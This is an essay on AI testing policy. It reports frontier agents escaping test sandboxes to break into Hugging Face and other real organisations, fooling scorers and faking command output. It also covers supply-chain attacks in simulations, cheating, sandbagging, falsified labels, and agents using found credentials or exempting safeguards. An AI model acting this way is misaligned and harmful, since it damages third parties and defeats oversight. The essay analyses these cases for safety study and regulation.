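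*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the attacker. They imagined a skilled team that had good training software, could gather specialised data, and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To be cautious, the researchers gave this imaginary team OpenAI's own most effective training methods.

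The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to search the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

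The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. But the modified model beat OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High, on only one of four main tests, by one point. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model.

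The hacking training achieved very little. The model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any of the tasks without hints. The model often wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live network.

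OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in any area tested. Another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI released the models.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the comparison with other models was uneven. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their scaffolding was simple, and they didn't try restoring the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

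The test was also limited to what an attacker could do in August 2025. People keep inventing better scaffolding and training methods, and they can apply these to weights published years earlier. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test with each new method and withdraw the model if it fails. OpenAI can also retest gpt-oss, but could do little more than warn people about the result.

The reassuring result is out of date as a guide to open models in general. In 2025 the researchers expected that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. A year later, Zhipu was delaying an open model because it was too good at hacking. The method is still useful, but a developer who applied it today might well get a less reassuring result.

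A law could require a test like this before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. An outside tester would need training methods about as good as those of the best attackers, and the test would be expensive enough that small developers would struggle to afford it. But the law could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already public. This exemption would follow from the idea of marginal risk and spare most small developers.

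### Safeguards that last

Developers would have less to fear from publishing a model's weights if they could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but so far they have had limited success. The Next Web notes that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can remove a model's trained-in safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, cites research on why safeguards fail after fine-tuning and on how merging several models can make the result unsafe if one of them is unsafe.

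A more promising idea is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so an attacker has less to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. However, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when training gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The two findings may be compatible, since halving the biology data is a much weaker measure than removing all the dangerous parts.

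Some developers publish models with few safeguards to remove. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and UK AISI asked Kimi K3 to help develop attacks, it did so without refusing. A law could require developers to make their models refuse such requests, which would stop some careless or casual misuse but do much less against someone prepared to fine-tune the model.

### How long a restriction would last

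Open-weight models trail hosted ones, so a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of hosted models may only delay its arrival. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

These figures may understate the lag. At the index's usual pace of about 1.2 points a month, closing an 8-point gap would take six to seven months. The two estimates probably differ because scores rise in jumps, and the first closed model to pass a given score often passes it by several points.

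UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which looked only at hacking, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the open models are also much cheaper to run, and UK AISI warns that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

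In the earlier example, an American review finds on day 30 that the coding agent can break into a hospital's network, and the developer adds safeguards before releasing it. The rule doesn't bind developers in China. If the lag holds, one of them will publish an open model with the same ability, and perhaps no safeguards, between day 120 and day 210. The American rule will have given hospitals roughly three to six months to repair their systems.

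Six months could be long enough to prevent a great deal of harm, but only if someone tells the hospitals what the reviewers found. A testing law would therefore do more good if it required reviewers to warn the people most at risk. The time is less useful against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. Governments could use it to tighten control of dangerous materials, which Zuckerberg also recommends, but they would need to keep those controls in place after the open model arrived.

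A rule that exempted domestic open models could fail sooner, because a developer could avoid review by publishing its weights instead of selling access. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a review, but one already behind its competitors might. A rule that covered American open models but not foreign ones would also be weak, because American businesses could download a Chinese model.

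The lag also depends partly on what closed developers do. Some companies use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese developers rely on it to catch up, delaying an American release will delay them too, and the lag will shrink by less than the length of the delay. The Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

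The Chinese government could change the lag more abruptly. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials are considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Since Chinese companies make many of the best open models, such limits would probably widen the gap between open and closed models outside China. An American testing rule would then delay dangerous abilities for longer, but a company in Hugging Face's position might have no capable open model to turn to.

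## Whether behaviour in a sandbox predicts behaviour in use

Laws on testing and voluntary schemes both assume that a model's behaviour in a test helps predict its behaviour in use. Tests do find dangerous behaviour. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulated runs before its public release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked software outside its assignment 29.2% of the time. The test can't directly show how often Astra would do this while working for a customer.

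### The attacks UK AISI saw

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise. In the exercise, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model could not reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the response to every command. The testers drew on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

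They were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra sometimes prepared for these by making legitimate contributions to a project to win the developers' trust, inventing identities, and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

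Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In figures OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI reported a rate of 29.2% on 28 September, more than twice the higher of these, so the institute had presumably changed something about the test in between.

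UK AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In the released product, these programs should block this kind of activity, and OpenAI also monitors every session in which Astra uses tools. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product will attack anyone. It is better evidence of what the model may try when it is stuck and has an apparent way out, and no safeguard stops it. This matters to a regulator because safeguards sometimes fail and testers sometimes run models without them.

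UK AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and has seen other agents do so. When it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, agents took what its list of publications describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

OpenAI's own tests are mostly more favourable to Astra. In one, its researchers took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking puzzles, and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The table lists this result with other tests of the two models, including one by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

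| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Hidden answer in the test equipment | A substantial attack on the equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Access warnings in office work | Looking for a way around the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Commands that a second model had blocked | Retrying or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
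| Apollo's simulated research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Office tasks, with the confirmation rules users get | Harm such as a leak or an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay of real coding tasks | An action the user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol on every test except UK AISI's. One possible explanation is that UK AISI counted completed attacks, and a model that was equally willing but less skilled would complete fewer. Another is that OpenAI penalises cheating during training, and the effect may have carried over to a tempting server inside a puzzle but not to a long campaign on what looks like the open internet.

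Sol's failure rate ranges from about 0.1% to 64% across these tests, so a law that only required developers to report "the failure rate" would let them choose among very different numbers. A regulator comparing Astra with its predecessor could also find either model safer, depending on the test it used.

### Failures too rare to find

Most of the tests in the table are designed to tempt the model to misbehave. A regulator also needs to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, where a well-behaved agent might fail once in thousands of tasks. A clean test record is weaker evidence against such rare failures than it appears.

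Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and testers watch n independent runs. Each run has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a perfect record would occur less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

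For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%, or the one in 3,300 given earlier. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion users a week and each sends ten messages, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 3.6 million failures a week among those 12 billion messages. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 10,000 clean runs can't rule out 3.6 million. To bring the bound down to 100 failures a week, the testers would need 360 million clean runs.

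This arithmetic gives too low a bound if the runs are not independent or testers miss some failures. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and failures depend mostly on the scenario, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is closer to 3%. If their monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

A small sample can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a test of that size was more than enough to detect the problem. Testers may need much larger samples as models improve.

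Long tasks make large samples expensive. In December 2026 UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models try to break into. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten thousand runs at that price would cost about $4.3 million. If testers could afford only ten runs of some equally long task, and all ten were clean, the true failure rate could still be 26%. (The exact formula gives a slightly lower bound than 3/n for so few runs.)

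Testers can find rare failures sooner by choosing difficult cases, as OpenAI did with its hardest hacking puzzles. But they then can't tell how often those failures will happen in use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test sets don't represent ordinary traffic. A regulator needs difficult cases to learn what can go wrong and a representative sample to learn how often it does.

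OpenAI's best attempt at a representative sample is a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. For each task, the researchers removed the last reply from the conversation and had the new model write its own. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. Another model then graded the new model's actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

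In the replay of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4. With no level 4 flags in that many tasks, the upper bound on the level 4 rate is about one in 18,000, so at a million tasks a day there could still be as many as 55 level 4 actions daily. The level 3 rate would produce about 630 flags a day. Customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI regards the replay mainly as evidence about internal use. Even so, the replay is much closer to an estimate of real behaviour than a count of refusals is.

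The level 3 cases also involve actions a coding agent might take at work. When asked to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, Astra searched the service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, Astra added an exception to a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code onto the live system. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

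### When the model suspects a test

Even a very large sample can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, or worse, if it concludes that nothing around it is real and its actions can't hurt anyone.

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model search the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for remarks about being in a test. They then report the share of runs that contain such a remark. This method misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and it can't establish whether a suspicion changed what the model did.

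In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A plausible reason is that training consists largely of graded tasks, so a model that works out what the grader rewards tends to score higher.

Apollo's 2026 tests found higher rates of models mentioning that they were being evaluated. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, the rate was 27.7% of samples for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures don't continue the 2025 series, because the rate depends on the scenarios as well as the model. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. That applies to its own finding of 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs.

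OpenAI's replay of real tasks looks much less like a test. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. After the researchers removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unstated awareness might.

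Replays have practical limits too. They require a large store of past conversations, which a start-up won't have and an outside tester has to get from the developer. A replay of last month's tasks also can't include the work that users will only attempt once they have a more capable model. A testing law could reasonably require large developers to give evaluators access to past conversations, but these are often private, so the law would need strict rules on who could read them.

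Astra's suspicion that it might be in a simulation also appears to have influenced UK AISI's attack tests, though nobody yet knows how much. Astra frequently considered the possibility, and it sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real networks. UK AISI has been running further experiments to find out.

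There is good reason not to dismiss the result in the meantime. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A model that is careful only when it believes its surroundings are real is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. The original Codex traffic that OpenAI used for its replay consisted entirely of real work, yet the reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.76% of tasks.

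Testers could try to remove the clues, but an agent with a command line can find many. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Measurements of evaluation awareness are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little. A future model might therefore appear less aware of being tested than Astra because it had stopped writing down its suspicions. A law that set a maximum rate of stated awareness would be a mistake, since developers could meet it by training models not to state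 their suspicions.

### Cheating

A model can also spoil a test without suspecting that it is being tested, by taking a shortcut the testers didn't intend. UK AISI measured this in capture-the-flag puzzles, like those OpenAI used to train gpt-oss in hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that runs the test.

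The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The institute had a language model review the full record of each run.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
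| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates of attempted cheating, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Most of the attempts may have failed. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute thinks the details of training affect cheating more than ability does.

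When UK AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the forbidden action. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, notes that developers, users and independent evaluators use evaluations to track what models can do and to inform decisions. Cheating distorts the results they use for this. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, gets the answer to 20 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 50% if the testers discard those runs.

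In June 2026, METR got three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and didn't regard the figures as robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 40% to 60%, its time horizon moves from below that length to above it. It would have been unclear whether a law covering models above a certain time horizon applied to Sol.

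If the purpose of a test is to learn how a model behaves, the cheating is itself a finding. A customer who tells a coding agent to make a failing program pass its tests doesn't want the agent to delete the tests. An agent that has often taken such shortcuts in a sandbox may well take them in use, where the customer may not check. UK AISI's figures are therefore some evidence of how models behave in use, although hacking exercises encourage rule-breaking more than most jobs do.

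Cheating can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that cheats hasn't shown the ability the task was meant to measure. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, has the opposite effect. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra has ever done so unprompted, but a regulator that exempts models with low scores should check that they didn't underperform on purpose.

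Developers can also distort results by training a model on the tests used to evaluate it. To reduce this risk, OpenAI sensibly wrote the tests on access warnings and blocked commands only after it had finished training Astra, and it generated half of one set of attack prompts with a program that it hadn't used to produce training data. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account of these precautions unless an auditor could inspect the training records.

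### Differences between the test and the job

An agent's mistakes can depend on what happened an hour earlier, what it found in a file, and which of its tools stopped working. The single-prompt tests that Anthropic criticised in November 2026 can't show these dependencies. Testers can also miss a problem because they didn't look for it. OpenAI missed one this way in 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and had to withdraw it within days.

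The rules and tools around a model change its behaviour, sometimes greatly. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with and without a policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user. Sol caused harm, such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks rose very slightly. Testers should therefore at least try the loosest settings customers can choose.

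The data and systems in a sandbox are usually tidier than real ones, even when testers build them carefully. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network. For Zero Energy, UK AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps to build a much better defended network, without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

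Help Net Security lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well inside the virtual machines, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network also had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

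Other differences made the test harder than attacking some real targets. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the old, forgotten systems that attackers often exploit. UK AISI also thought that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

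A simulation can therefore overstate a model's danger in some ways and understate it in others, and testers can't correct for this by simply scaling down their results. But they can publish a list of differences between the simulation and real networks, as UK AISI did, so that anyone responsible for a particular network can judge which ones apply. A hospital with old equipment and no night-time security staff, for example, has much more reason to worry about the Zero Energy result than a bank does.

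Tests that are too short are easier to fix, but lengthening them is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, so if UK AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures. AISI has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. Tests of behaviour can also be too short. In OpenAI's replay, the model wrote only the last reply of each conversation, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it works alone for several days.

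Testers who rely on known failures will also miss new ones. UK AISI found Astra's supply-chain attacks because other models had already carried out similar ones, and it thinks evaluators could use past incidents this way much more widely. It says finding failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem. Required tests will probably lag too, because regulators will write them after incidents.

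### The weakest piece of evidence

Singh and colleagues offer a way of putting such evidence together. They ask the developer to state exactly what it claims about the deployed system and to list every kind of evidence without which the argument would fail. Reviewers then grade each kind as strong, moderate, weak or absent. The claim gets the lowest grade on the list:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

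Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the list of necessary kinds of evidence, and e(d) is the grade of each.

Suppose the company with the coding agent claims that it is safe to use with customers' real accounts, because in 10,000 sandbox runs it never used a password that nobody had given it. A reviewer might grade the evidence like this:

| What the claim needs | What the company has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
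| A full record of each run | Logs of every file opened and every command | Strong |
| Results that others can reproduce | A fixed model version, with saved tasks and settings | Strong |
| A wide range of situations | 100 scenarios, each run 100 times | Moderate |
| Resistance to manipulation | A few simple tests with malicious instructions hidden in files | Weak |
| Similarity to real work | Invented one-hour tasks, in many of which the agent wrote that it suspected a test | Weak |
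| Proof that permission controls limit what it can do with real accounts | Nothing, because every password in the sandbox was fake | Absent |

The claim as a whole is therefore unsupported. Singh and colleagues give the same grade to the claim that high scores on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two sets of simulated websites and tools, prove that agents are safe with real accounts.

The rule is useful mainly for deciding what the company should do next. Another million runs with fake passwords would not change the overall grade. If the company tested its permission controls on real but unimportant accounts and the controls worked, the grade could rise to weak. To reach moderate, the company would then have to improve both the manipulation tests and the realism of the tasks. It could instead claim only that the agent did not use the planted passwords in these 10,000 runs, with these tools. That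 claim might already deserve a strong grade, but few customers would find it reassuring.

The grades are not probabilities. An agent with weak evidence may be safe, and strong grades throughout would not prove that it was, because the parts might interact in ways nobody tested. People could also dispute the grades. A developer could leave an awkward item off the list, and although Singh and colleagues forbid this, someone independent would have to enforce the rule.

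A more serious objection is that a regulator who demanded strong evidence on every line might never approve anything. The best evidence of how an agent handles real work comes from real use, and the developer can't collect it until it has released the agent to someone. The rule makes more sense if a regulator applies it at each step of a staged release and asks only for enough evidence to justify releasing the agent to the next group of users. Moderate evidence might be enough for 50 volunteers with backups, but not for a million customers.

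The company could also make its claim depend less on the agent's behaviour. If the agent's account has no permission to open the customer's live database, the database may be safe even if the agent finds a password and tries to use it. Singh and colleagues accept this kind of argument, but the barrier improves the grade only if the company shows that it works, including against an agent that is looking for a way through.

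## Whether a sandbox can contain the model under test

To measure a model's full capabilities, testers have to remove whatever would limit it. If a coding agent refuses to attack a network, or a classifier blocks the attempt, the testers learn how well the safeguards work but very little about what someone who stole the weights could do. So they turn the classifiers off, sometimes use a version trained to refuse less, and give the agent a command line, a target and a large computing budget. The sandbox is then the main barrier between the agent and other people's computers, and nobody yet knows how capable the agent is of breaking out.

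A legal duty to test would make developers run models in sandboxes more often and in more places. Whether this would make the public safer depends partly on whether the sandboxes can contain the models, and several failed to do so in 2026.

### Kinds of barrier

The barrier that requires the least computing power is process isolation, usually with a container. A container gives a program its own view of files and networks, but the program still shares the host computer's operating system with everything else running there. A developer can start thousands of containers in seconds, and they are realistic test environments because companies run much of their own software in them. But one flaw in the shared operating system can expose the host.

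A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so to escape, an agent also has to defeat the software that runs the imitation. That software has flaws too, such as in the parts that imitate a screen or a disk drive. Testers can remove those parts, but programs that need them will no longer run. Virtual machines can also distort a test, as when UK AISI's Zero Energy network had to run without one of Windows' password protections.

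Network limits control where an agent can connect. An agent with no internet access can't install packages or look up documentation, which human programmers do routinely. Testers can keep local copies of packages on an internal server, but the agent can then attack that server. They can also have a language model imitate the internet. UK AISI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which often suspected that it was in a simulation.

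The strongest barrier is a set of physically separate machines with no connection to anything outside. It is also the hardest to use with a frontier model, which needs a cluster of expensive chips. If the agent's commands run on an isolated computer while the model runs in the developer's data centre, the two have to be connected. To remove that connection, the developer must copy the weights to the isolated site and buy enough chips to run them there. Because the site is cut off, the agent can interact only with copies or imitations of outside systems.

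### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the set of hacking puzzles mentioned earlier, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the classifiers were off so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but many could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

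Some of the puzzles may have been impossible. OpenAI has never seen a model solve 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they began leaving each other messages on the shared service. Agents that couldn't solve a puzzle looked for other ways to score, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful.

Staff had several chances to notice.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
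|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service during other work | An internal team saw some of the forbidden access and the messages |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert by scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Sent so much traffic that the service crashed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
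| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 19 July | Set off another alert inside OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated, connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and began stopping the tests |

The cryptographer Matthew Green is harsher about this record than OpenAI is. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team that saw the messages in May did nothing about them, and that the July rebuild left a publicly known operating system flaw unpatched for weeks after its discovery.

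Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and produced the best count of the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The research model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, puts Sol's share at roughly 5%.

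According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

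OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, and activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running, cut network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on OpenAI's systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every use of the research model's family, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

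The outside inquiry was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR notes where it thinks anything important is missing. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the account of the missed warnings is mostly OpenAI's own. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts.

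METR found that agents had faked the output of a command in about 7% of the transcripts. This matters for anyone who plans to rely on logs, because those records showed events that hadn't happened. The examples were small trials that a reader could easily spot. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's count unless OpenAI means only attempts to alter a record afterwards.

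### Tests that were never sealed

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

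Claude reached the internet without having to bypass any safeguards. The tests ran at Irregular, an outside evaluation company, on machines that had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

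The three models reacted differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
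- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

This order is encouraging because the newest model behaved best. But it is based on six runs of three different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

The earliest of these breaches took place in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic's review process supports that complaint, because the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, it has about a 6% chance of picking at least one of six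 bad ones.

By September the number of incidents had grown. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, reports that Anthropic later assessed four incidents and traced them all to the same misconfiguration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that have also reported agents misbehaving, and Green mentions attacks on websites by Google's Gemini.

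Models have also taken unauthorised actions during government tests. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs described earlier. The institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They were relying on the model to stay within its task.

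These cases call for different remedies. Anthropic's partner had left the connection open, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped, but a careful check of the settings would have found the mistake before the first run. At OpenAI, the settings were roughly as intended, and the agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw. A checklist wouldn't have revealed that flaw, but it might have prompted someone to ask why the agents needed the shared service at all.

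### Whether ordinary security is enough

Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security products, argues that the outcome still depends on long-standing security fundamentals. Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the shared service, let a test continue after an alert, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and not resumed them until they understood what had happened, the July attack would probably not have occurred, even with the unknown flaws still in place.

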